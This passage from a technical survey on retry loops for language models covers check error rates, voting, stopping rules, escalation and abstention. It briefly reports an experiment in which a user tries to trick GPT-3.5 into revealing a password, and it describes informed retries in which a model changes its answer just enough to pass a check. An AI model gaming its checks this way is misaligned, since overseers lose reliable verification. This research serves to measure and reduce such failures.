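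The table applies the formula to two problems, using a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | $p=0.3$: right | Wrong | No answer | $p=0.05$: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 57% | 15% | 29% | 12% | 25% | 64% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

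The check is equally accurate on both problems, but on the harder one the model produces 19 wrong answers for every right one, so even a tenth of the wrong answers outnumber the right ones. To raise the harder problem's ceiling to 79%, the check would have to accept only about 1.2% of wrong answers. Rejecting right answers does less harm when the check rarely accepts wrong ones. If $f$ is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and a lower $\tau$ only increases the number of attempts.

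*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that retry each step of a long task until a check accepts it. False acceptances add up over many steps. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong, about 40% of 50-step tasks contain at least one wrong step.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues used this limit to argue that resampling can't always make up for a model's weakness. Their main experiment used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether it was right.

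One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Returning nothing scored 0, and they did not count the computation used. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong answers rose more slowly with the number of attempts, so their best limits could be much higher when the penalty was low.

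More attempts can lower the total value because the problems that remain in the loop are increasingly hard, the same selection effect that makes repair rates fall. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard tasks right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. The table shows the tasks that reach each attempt.

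| Attempt | Hard tasks among those remaining | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 13% | 22% | 38% |

On any one task, an accepted answer is as reliable on the fourth attempt as on the first. Only the mix of tasks changes.

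*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-examined accepted answers and found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts. Judge models underestimated how many were wrong. The paper also estimates that if a problem needs about $N$ attempts before the check accepts anything, $s$ is about $1/N$, so the wrong share of accepted answers is about $N(1-p)f$. For a hard problem with a false-acceptance rate of 2%, an answer accepted after about 20 attempts has close to a 40% chance of being wrong.

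In Rykhtik's programming experiment, the final tests rejected 17 of Ornith's 54 accepted first answers (31%) and 8 of its 15 accepted retries (53%), counting blind and informed retries together. Gemma's rate did not rise, as the tests rejected 9 of its 49 accepted first answers (18%) and 2 of its 13 accepted retries (15%). These counts are too small to be conclusive.

### Whether stronger models fool tests more often

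Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher false-positive rates on HumanEval. Iyengar found the opposite, using programs that Stroebl's team had released. Across 17 models, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy was 0.97.

Both results can be true because the rates have different denominators. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is $f$. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is $1-a/s$. The table combines Iyengar's two false-acceptance rates with invented accuracies of 10% and 87%, for 1,000 programs from each model. It assumes the tests accept every correct program.

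| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 130 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 (1.5%) | 40 (31%) |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

The stronger model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often as the weaker model's, probably because its remaining mistakes involve unusual inputs that the tests don't cover. But it writes so few wrong programs that its accepted answers are still more reliable.

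A developer deciding whether to trust an accepted answer needs to know what share of passing answers are wrong. The comparison by Stroebl and colleagues also shows that retries can raise a weak model's accuracy only up to a ceiling. If that ceiling is below a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy, no number of retries will close the gap. On HumanEval+, several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

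Iyengar's rate matters when a developer changes the model but keeps the check, because a false-acceptance rate measured on the old model may be far too low for the new one. Adjusting the threshold can help if the check returns a score, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model.

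These models are old, but fixed tests still pass many doubtful answers from recent models, as Ma and colleagues showed in their audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

### When more judges help

When no test can check an answer, a developer might take a majority vote among several judge models. Iyengar tested this on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, sending each call to one of eight judge models at random and comparing the verdict from one call with the majority verdict from nine calls.

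With nine calls, the share of right answers returned changed by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points on MATH-500. On GPQA, it rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

A majority vote makes the judges' more likely verdict on an answer even more likely. A majority of nine calls accepts a wrong answer 95% of the time if each call has a 75% chance of accepting it, but only 5% of the time if each call has a 25% chance. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so more votes made those answers more likely to be accepted.

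More votes also make right answers more likely to pass, so the ceiling depends on both changes. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts. Compared with a single call, the vote lowers the ceiling if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03, so the ratio of right to wrong answers accepted barely changed. On GPQA, the same increase in calls reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the number of right ones by 7%. A developer can measure both factors on a small labelled sample before paying for extra judges.

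Some learned checks hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, where retry loops depend on them most. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) simulated retries on 414 GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, with up to two attempts per question. With a perfect check, the loop would have returned right answers to 23.3% of the questions. With the reward model ArmorRM as the check, and its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, the loop returned right answers to 1.0% and wrong answers to 7.8%. ArmorRM also accepted only about 5% of right answers, so it did no better than accepting answers at random.

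Another reward model, which scores each step of a solution, did better on 173 hard MATH-500 problems. At the same 5% setting, it returned right answers to 12.6% of the problems and wrong answers to 7.2%, so more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Choosing the number of checkers and the threshold

A stricter vote lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more right ones, so it takes more attempts. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol propose a way to choose the number of checkers and the number of approvals required. In their loop, called Repeated Checking with Regeneration, $n$ copies of a checking model vote independently on each answer. If at least $k$ approve, the program returns the answer. Otherwise it makes a blind resample and the checkers vote again.

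If one checker approves a right answer with probability $g$, at least $k$ of $n$ checkers approve it with probability

$$\tau=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}g^i(1-g)^{n-i}.$$

Replacing $g$ in the same sum with a checker's approval rate for wrong answers gives $f$. The share of returned answers that are wrong is then $f(1-p)/s$. If a check costs $r$ times as much as writing an answer, each returned answer costs $(1+nr)/s$ times as much as an unchecked one.

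Watts and Sokol first tested the method on a question about a quadratic equation. GPT-4o-mini almost always solved it, but when a user then insisted on a wrong solution, the model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 runs. Copies of the same model, used as checkers, approved 72.9% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong ones. Each check cost 29% as much as an answer. The table applies the formulas to these rates.

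| Approvals required | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Returned answers that are wrong | Cost per returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 99% | 36% | 37% | 4.6 |
| 3 of 6 | 95% | 11% | 15% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 80% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 of 6 | 48% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 14.9 |
| 6 of 9 | 79% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 12.0 |

A program computes the failure rate and cost for every combination of $n$ and $k$. It discards any combination that has both a higher failure rate and a higher cost than another, then picks the cheapest one that meets the developer's target. If the developer wants at most 1% of returned answers to be wrong, requiring six approvals out of nine costs less than requiring five out of six, because it rejects far fewer right answers.

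Watts and Sokol then ran the loop with six checkers until it had returned 1,000 answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. In a second experiment, a user tried to trick GPT-3.5 into revealing a password, and the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

The paper gives the threshold in both runs as four approvals. However, its predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% are what its formulas give for three approvals, while four would give about 3.7% and 0.4%. The acceptance rate in the mathematics run also fits three. The experiments therefore probably tested a threshold of three approvals out of six, and the stricter settings remain untested.

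The formulas assume that all wrong answers are equally convincing. Suppose that one wrong answer in ten fools every checker and the other nine fool none. The average approval rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that six checkers will all approve a wrong answer one time in a million, but they will actually do so one time in ten. Watts and Sokol therefore offer a second estimate, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. It predicted failure rates of 17.2% and 4.2%, both within the 95% intervals of the measured rates. On the mathematics question, it also put the expected cost of a tenfold reduction in failures at 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked answer, up from 3.8 times.

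Watts and Sokol prove that stricter votes can push the failure rate as low as a developer likes if the answer the checkers approve most often is a good one. If the checkers prefer some wrong answer to every right one, a stricter vote will favour that wrong answer. They project failure rates as low as one in a trillion, but they estimated approval rates from only 100 sampled answers in one experiment and 50 in the other. Samples this small can't rule out a rare wrong answer that most checkers would approve.

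Running the checkers one after another saves calls without changing which answers pass, since the program can stop as soon as an answer has enough approvals or can no longer get them.

### One attempt, or stopping at the first acceptance

With only one attempt, the success formula reduces to $a=\tau p$, so filtering without a retry lowers the number of right answers returned whenever the check rejects any of them. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, using patches from an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model. Returning every patch resolved 32.5% of the issues, while returning only those that a judge model scored above 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

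This comparison counts returning nothing as a failure, the same as returning a wrong patch, so the filter may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does real harm. When only right answers counted, the best choice was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Once an answer passes the check, more attempts add little unless the system can rank the accepted answers. Each accepted answer to a problem has the same chance of being right, so picking one at random from several is no better than returning the first. Iyengar simulated both policies on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using the problems' public tests as the check. Stopping at the first accepted answer gave about the same success rate and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unresolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56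 percentage points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80).

Sampling more answers can be worthwhile if they are ranked well. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many checks gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that judges accepted. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

### Retries that respond to the check

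The formulas so far apply to blind resamples. In an informed retry, the model may use the reason for the rejection to change its answer just enough to pass the check. The false-acceptance rate can then rise from one attempt to the next, even on the same problem.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, give a stopping rule that accounts for repeated retries. It needs records of past runs in which someone has labelled every attempt as right or wrong. At each round, the program compares the new answer's score with the scores of wrong answers from the same round in past runs. The result is an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1% chance of an e-value of 100 or more.

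The program divides the permitted error among the rounds. If at most 10% of first acceptances may be wrong and the loop has ten rounds with equal shares, an answer needs an e-value of about 100 to pass on its own. A longer loop therefore needs stronger evidence at each round. Equal shares can be too cautious, so Hegazy and colleagues use the past runs to relax these thresholds where possible.

The guarantee holds no matter how the model adapts within a run, as long as new runs resemble the recorded ones. The method also needs a lot of data, because an e-value can't exceed the number of recorded wrong answers for that round plus one, so an e-value of 100 requires at least 99 such answers.

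Repeated repair can also make correct answers wrong. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B rewrite its answers to school mathematics questions using a deliberately unsuitable repair prompt. Five required rounds lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. Stopping when a majority of eight checks accepted the answer kept accuracy at 69.0%, so nearly all of the loss came from rewriting answers after they had been accepted. In a related test, independent resampling did not cause a comparable drop.

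Wu and colleagues' own rule allows another repair only if it is more likely to fix the answer than to break it, which applies the break-even rule at each round. It reached 72.2%, but the difference from making no repairs could be due to chance.

### Setting the retry limit

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $C$. If computation is free, an accepted answer is worth returning when its chance of being right is above

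$$\frac{C}{1+C}.$$

With $C=2$, this threshold is 67%. If a developer knew each problem's difficulty, it would make sense to retry the problem with a 79% ceiling until the check accepted an answer, and not to attempt the one with a 32% ceiling at all. Because the system doesn't know how hard a new problem is, and each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard, it makes sense to allow a limited number of attempts.

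When a system runs the same problems repeatedly, as in regression testing, it can use past results to decide which ones to abandon early. In Bae's simulations, Pythia-1.4B, a small and weak model, had an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem. Allocating those attempts based on a related model's record on the same problems raised the share solved from about 14% to 27%. Estimating difficulty from the problem text alone gave little or no benefit. In separate runs, the gain from using past results was 11.1 points with a perfect check but only 0.6 when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers.

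For new problems, a developer can set one limit from a labelled sample that resembles the real work:

1. Run the model several times on each sample problem, and record whether each attempt is right and whether the check accepts it.
2. For each attempt number $k$, keep only the problems on which the check rejected every earlier attempt. Measure the share whose next attempt is right and accepted, $A_k$, and the share whose next attempt is wrong but accepted, $B_k$.
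3. Allow attempt $k$ only if $A_k-C B_k$ is greater than the cost of running it, and stop at the first attempt that fails this test.

In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 84% of the answers accepted on the first attempt were right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Let $C$ be the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. If computation is free, the rule allows two attempts when $C=1$, one when $C$ is 2 or 4, and none when $C=8$. If a wrong answer is no worse than returning nothing, only the cost of computation limits the number of attempts.

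If too few sample problems reach the later attempts to measure them, the false-acceptance rate $f$ gives a rough limit on the number of attempts. On a problem that the model can't solve, the loop returns a wrong answer within $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-f)^N$, which is close to $Nf$ when $Nf$ is small. With $f=5\%$, this probability reaches 56% after 16 attempts. To keep it at or below 5%, a developer can allow five attempts if $f$ is 1%, but only one if $f$ is 5%. The developer should measure $f$ on hard problems, which are the ones that stay in the loop, and measure it again whenever the model or the check changes.

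## Retrying compared with other fixes at inference time

The money spent on a retry could instead go toward more samples and a vote among them, a longer chain of reasoning, a stronger model or part of a person's time. To compare these options at equal cost, a developer needs to know how much each additional right answer costs, which can be far more than the average cost per right answer.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, replayed recorded agent runs in different orders, stopping each sequence at the first verified success or at a limit on attempts. For one configuration of OpenHands, a software agent, raising the limit from one attempt to four increased completions from 59.7% to 70.0% of tasks. The cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, and average spending per task rose from about $0.42 to $0.92. Each additional completion cost about $5, seven times as much as a completion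 on the first attempt.

Huang proves that the cost of each additional right answer never falls from one attempt to the next if attempts at a task are independent and cost the same. In Verma's Python experiment, the first two of eight retries produced about half of the total gain. Another fix is the better choice once it adds right answers at a lower cost than the next retry would.

### Voting and choosing among samples

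Majority voting over several samples doesn't require a way to check answers, so it can help on tasks where no check exists. But it selects the model's most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Suppose a model picks the right option on a four-option question 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time. A vote over many runs would almost never return the right option, because the wrong one is more common. Three attempts with a perfect check would find the right option 66% of the time. If the right option were the most common, a large enough vote would nearly always return it without any check.

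Voting often lowers the chance of a right answer on hard science questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, with the largest drops being 47 and 46 percentage points, respectively.

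Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average could rise despite the number of declines because that count includes even a fall from 2% to zero, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The better objection to voting here is the number of runs it requires. Qwen's gain of 2.7 points took 63 extra runs per question, or more than 2,000 for each additional right answer.

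Bahuguna also tried taking the full vote only when the model seemed unsure, meaning that fewer than 75% of eight samples agreed. Otherwise, the program returned the majority answer. For Qwen, this gave 36.8% accuracy with 63% of the samples, saving computation without improving the answers. These are old, small models, and voting would help more with a model that usually favours the right answer.

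When a judge model chooses among the samples, the system can return a right answer that appeared only once, provided the judge identifies it as correct.

### Retrying on the model's own confidence

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, combined retrying with this kind of selection on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program, which they call a metacognitive harness, works as follows:

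1. Before solving a problem, the model rates how likely it is to know the solution.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A classifier trained on 100 other problems combines the two ratings and either accepts the answer or calls for another attempt.
4. The next prompt includes the earlier answers, their confidence ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but leaves out the earlier reasoning.
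5. If there are several attempts, a separate call reads the reasoning and answers, without the ratings, and selects one.

Cao and colleagues compared this with other ways of using computation on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. The last column shows each method's extra computation divided by its gain over a single attempt.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per additional right answer |
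|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 | – |
| Self-Refine (the model critiques and revises its answer) | 52.4% | $0.45 | about $4 |
| Forced longer reasoning | 51.5% | $0.67 | about $12 |
| Four samples, a reward model picks one | 49.8% | $1.32 | about $69 |
| Four samples, a language model combines them | 53.7% | $1.42 | about $21 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | $0.78 | about $6 |

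The harness had the highest accuracy, at little more than half the cost of drawing four samples and combining them with a language model. Self-Refine was the cheapest way to gain a few points of accuracy. Using the harness instead of Self-Refine cost about $7 more for each additional right answer.

Much of the sampling methods' loss comes from selecting a wrong answer when a right one is available. At least one of four independent samples was right on 60.5% of questions, but the answer the reward model chose was right on only 49.8%. The harness found a right answer on 62.2% and returned one on 56.9%.

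It is less clear that the model's confidence caused the gain. On a separate 100-question test, the harness scored 47.0%, about one question better than the 45.7% from retrying at random with the same average number of attempts. Including the full earlier reasoning in the retry prompt lowered accuracy to 40.0%, which fits the anchoring seen in informed retries, but the intervals for all these scores are wide.

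The full results suggest that confidence can help decide where to use extra computation. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on questions where the model's first confidence rating was low, and fell from 67% to 64% where it was high. Other models may give less useful ratings. Of the nine models that Cao and colleagues examined, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all their tests of whether the ratings ranked answers correctly and matched actual accuracy.

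### Longer reasoning and recovery within one trace

A model that reasons at length can correct a mistake before it gives an answer, so nothing outside the model has to detect the error.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how often open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reach the right answer despite faults in their reasoning. GPT-4o read each trace and marked faults such as invalid inferences and factual errors. On MATH-500, models trained to reason at length still reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with at least one fault, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, these recovery rates were 16.8% and 6.3%.

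On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the order reversed, with 11.1% for the reasoning models and 24.5% for the others. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's form helps on these questions. Among faulty text traces, those in which the model revised an earlier step were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer.

The recovery rate overstates how often models repair their own errors, because the list of faults includes "lucky guess" (a right answer reached by wrong reasoning), and every lucky guess counts as a recovery. The two groups of models also fail on different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

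Making a model reason for longer than it otherwise would is a weaker fix. For the forced-reasoning row in the table above, the program added a cue such as "Wait" whenever Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished before a target length. Each additional right answer cost about twice as much as with the harness. The added reasoning continues from everything the model has already written, including any early mistake.

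Many current models have an effort setting, which makes it possible to retry with more reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) evaluates a ladder that starts at the lowest effort and, after a failure, makes one new attempt at the highest. If the two runs cost $c_L$ and $c_H$, and the low-effort run succeeds with probability $p_L$, the ladder costs $c_L+(1-p_L)c_H$ on average. That is less than always using high effort when

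$$p_L>\frac{c_L}{c_H}.$$

If a low-effort run costs a fifth as much as a high-effort run, the ladder saves money as long as low effort solves more than 20% of the problems. This assumes that high-effort runs aren't longer after a low-effort failure, although they may be on harder problems. The ladder also needs a check to identify the low-effort successes. The evaluation used the recorded benchmark results for this, so a deployed ladder with a weaker check would do worse.

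### Rolling back part of an answer

Rollback, which restarts from just before an error, needs a way to locate the error and a model that can continue from a partial output.

*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback for code. Their program generates one line at a time, completes the unfinished code just enough to run it, and checks it for syntax errors, repetition and failures on the public tests. When a check fails, the program returns to the line where the error appeared. If the reported line is unusable or keeps failing, it returns to the statement with the most uncertain token. It also lowers the probability of the continuation that failed.

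The control restarts from the original prompt, with the same limit of 1,536 generated tokens per task. The table shows results for CodeLlama-7B.

| Method | HumanEval (164 tasks) | Average tokens | CodeForces (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 23.17% | 1,224 | 2.22% |
| Roll back to the reported error line | 32.32% | 935 | 2.22% |
| Full method, with uncertainty | 41.46% | 644 | 4.44% |

On HumanEval, the full method solved 30 more tasks than restarting did and used about half as many tokens. On the harder contest problems, it solved four of 90 and restarting solved two, but these counts are too small to establish a difference.

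The restart control was weak, however. It ran at a temperature of 0.2, so a second program would often closely resemble the first. In a separate test, CodeLlama-7B solved 23% of HumanEval with no restart. The main comparisons covered seven models at a temperature of zero, where a restart should reproduce the same program. Rollback avoided this problem by penalising the failed continuation. It could also run the tests after every line without using any of the budget, which counted only generated tokens. A blind resample at a higher temperature would be a fairer comparison and might close part of the gap.

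Continuing from a failed attempt can also preserve the error. Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, studied this in the Tiny Recursive Model, which is not a language model but a network of a few million parameters that solves grid puzzles. It repeatedly updates two sets of numbers: an answer state, which it converts into the completed grid, and a reasoning state, which it does not output. A small component scores how likely the grid is to be right, and a low score triggers a retry.

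Illouz varied whether a retry continued from the failed states or restarted from the initial ones, and which state received fresh random values. The table shows the share of first-pass failures solved within 16 retries.

| Retry | Sudoku-Extreme (141 failures) | Pencil puzzles (96 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, changing nothing | 74% | 16% |
| Continue with a new reasoning state | 74% | 19% |
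| Continue with a new answer state | 89% | 34% |
| Restart with a new answer state | 88% | 40% |

Most of the failed Sudoku attempts only needed more steps, which is a reason to continue. On the pencil puzzles, continuing seldom helped until the program replaced the failed answer. With the answer replaced, restarting worked about as well as continuing, and the restarts could run in parallel.

The restarting version, gated answer resampling, raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4% on Sudoku and from 68.8% to 85.6% on the pencil puzzles. It allowed up to 64 restarts and used 2.03 times the computation of a single pass on Sudoku and 7.08 times on the pencil puzzles. The check flagged 140 of the 141 Sudoku failures and 84 of the 96 pencil-puzzle failures without flagging any right answer. Few language-model tasks have a check that is this accurate and takes so little computation.

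### Escalating to a stronger model

A stronger model may solve problems that the first model keeps failing. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares coding models of different sizes with up to 50 attempts. On three collections of simpler tasks, model size had little effect on how often the selection rule found no suitable program among 50 attempts and had to fall back. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, this still happened on 38.9% of problems for a 7B model. The remaining advantage of larger models there came mainly from solutions that the 7B model never produced.

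*Resample or Reroute?* (Chen, 2026) compared retrying with the same model to switching to a larger one. After a program by Qwen2.5-7B failed the basic tests, one call to the 14B version did better than another call to the 7B model, by 2.9 points across all 152 Python tasks (95% interval 0.9 to 5.2). But a call to the 14B model takes roughly twice the computation, so the result doesn't show which option is better for the same amount of computation.

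A system might do better still by choosing between the models case by case. Let $\Delta$ be 1 when only escalation succeeds, −1 when only resampling does, and 0 otherwise. With hindsight, choosing the better action every time beats the better fixed rule by

$$\tfrac12 E|\Delta|-\tfrac12|E\Delta|.$$

This gap is positive whenever each action sometimes does better than the other, even if only by luck. Chen measured a gap of 2.7 points, but two interchangeable actions would have produced about 3.2. Neither of the two selection rules Chen trained did better than always escalating. The same problem affects any claim that a system should choose among several fixes because each one corrected some cases.

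Fu, Lin and colleagues argue in *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) that retries can make a cheap model expensive. They allowed up to five attempts per question and measured "token inflation", the cost of all attempts divided by the cost of one call. Qwen2.5-7B's token inflation was 1.33 on school mathematics and 4.25 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Even with retries, the model solved only 21.4% of the HotpotQA questions.

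The results are more mixed under their own prices. They price a call to Qwen2.5-7B at 1 unit, GPT-4o-mini at 3 and GPT-4o at 52. Multiplying each price by inflation and dividing by accuracy gives the approximate cost of a right answer on HotpotQA.

| Model | Inflation | Accuracy | Units per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.25 | 21.4% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.15 | 49.0% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 53.0% | 286 |

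GPT-4o-mini solved more than twice as many questions as the 7B model at about the same cost per right answer. GPT-4o solved only slightly more than GPT-4o-mini and cost about 15 times as much, so the moderately stronger model was the best choice.

More retries also did not always improve accuracy. On school mathematics, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 79.0% at the basic budget to 92.5% at five times that budget, then fell to 82.0% at ten times. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to failed attempts accumulating in the context. But a loop that stops at the first right answer, as in their other experiments, can't lose accuracy when allowed more attempts, so the fall must come from a different procedure or from variation between runs. The experiment also had no version that cleared the context after each failure, so it can't show whether the accumulated attempts were the cause.

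Fu and colleagues recommend escalation once the small model has passed its peak. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with one call, but at their prices five calls to the 7B model cost less than a tenth as much. If a reliable check is available, the small model is the better choice on these questions.

When a system escalates a question to another model, the new prompt should leave out the failed attempt. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 difficult school mathematics questions, with and without Qwen's full reasoning. On the 23 questions that Qwen had failed, GPT-4o got 17 right (73.9%) without the reasoning and 9 right (39.1%) with it. Eight answers changed, all from right to wrong ($p=0.008$), but with so few questions the 95% interval for the drop runs from 15.3 to 54.2 points. On the 77 questions that Qwen had solved, the reasoning made little difference. The drop is consistent with the evidence on anchoring,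 but its size is uncertain and may not apply to current models.

### When to switch models

In *RetryRoute*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides after each failure whether to retry, escalate or give up. They tested it on image-editing models, where a judge model accepts or rejects each edit. Across six models, a retry succeeded 17% to 53% as often as a first attempt.

The system compares how much GPU time each model would need for the next success. If an attempt takes $c$ seconds of GPU time and succeeds with probability $p$, given the failures so far, the time per success is $c/p$. The table applies this to a fast model, FLUX.2 klein, and a slower version of Qwen-Image-Edit. The times include 10 seconds for the judge.

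| Next attempt | Cost | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, first attempt | 15.7 s | about 67% | about 23 s |
| Fast model, after one failure | 15.7 s | 14.3% | 110 s |
| Slower model, after one failure by the fast model | 49.8 s | 43.6% | 114 s |
| Fast model, after two failures | 15.7 s | about 7% | about 220 s |

A system should retry the fast model only while it takes less time per success than the slower model, then escalate. Here, that means switching after the first or second failure. A system that used first-attempt success rates would keep retrying the fast model, because it would estimate only 23 seconds per success.

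A failure also lowers the other model's chances, because it suggests a hard request. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the two models' success rates on a request, with averages $p_a$ and $p_b$, then after a failure by model $a$, model $b$ succeeds with probability

$$p_b-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q_a,q_b)}{1-p_a}.$$

The covariance measures how much the models tend to succeed or fail on the same requests. The slower model's chance of success fell from 73.3% to 43.6% after one failure by the fast model. Because the models tend to fail on the same requests, choosing between them by simply comparing their costs per success isn't always optimal. RetryRoute therefore uses logged runs to estimate success rates for each combination of earlier failures, and plans the whole sequence of attempts.

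Cui and colleagues compared methods at an average budget of 50 seconds per request for one group of models and 120 seconds for another. For two of their collections, the table shows the share of requests that ended in an accepted edit.

| Method | GEdit English, 50 s | ImgEdit, 50 s | GEdit English, 120 s | ImgEdit, 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry one model | 81.7% | 78.9% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
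| Best earlier method | 83.8% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Same planner, first-attempt rates | 85.4% | 79.4% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| Fixed sequence, tuned on logs | 88.8% | 84.4% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| RetryRoute | 88.8% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |

Over all eight comparisons, RetryRoute beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.8 points. It beat retrying a single model by 3.5 to 13.3 points. Accounting for earlier failures helped with the first group of models, but the planner that ignored them did at least as well with the second group. A fixed sequence of models tuned on past runs scored within about a point of RetryRoute, so many developers could use that instead of the planner.

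The planner was more useful on busy servers, where it counted waiting time as part of each model's cost. In a simulation of light traffic, a plan of six fast attempts followed by the slower model delivered 82.7% of edits successfully within five minutes. At three times the traffic, the same plan delivered 9.3%, while one fast attempt followed by the slower model delivered 74.2%.

Some of the measured successes are false acceptances. A second judge confirmed 84% to 93% of the edits accepted on the first attempt, but only 51% to 75% of those accepted after a failure. Developers of language-model systems can use the same calculation, but they need to measure their own systems' success rates after failure with a check they trust.

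### Abstention and human review

RetryRoute abstains when no further sequence of attempts is worth its cost. This is often the best response when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations at each token to estimate whether the model is inventing a name, date or similar detail. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their system stopped generating and replied that it didn't know as soon as any token's score passed a threshold.

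At a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 100 questions, correct answers therefore fell from about 21 to about 10, and wrong answers fell from about 55 to about 9.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
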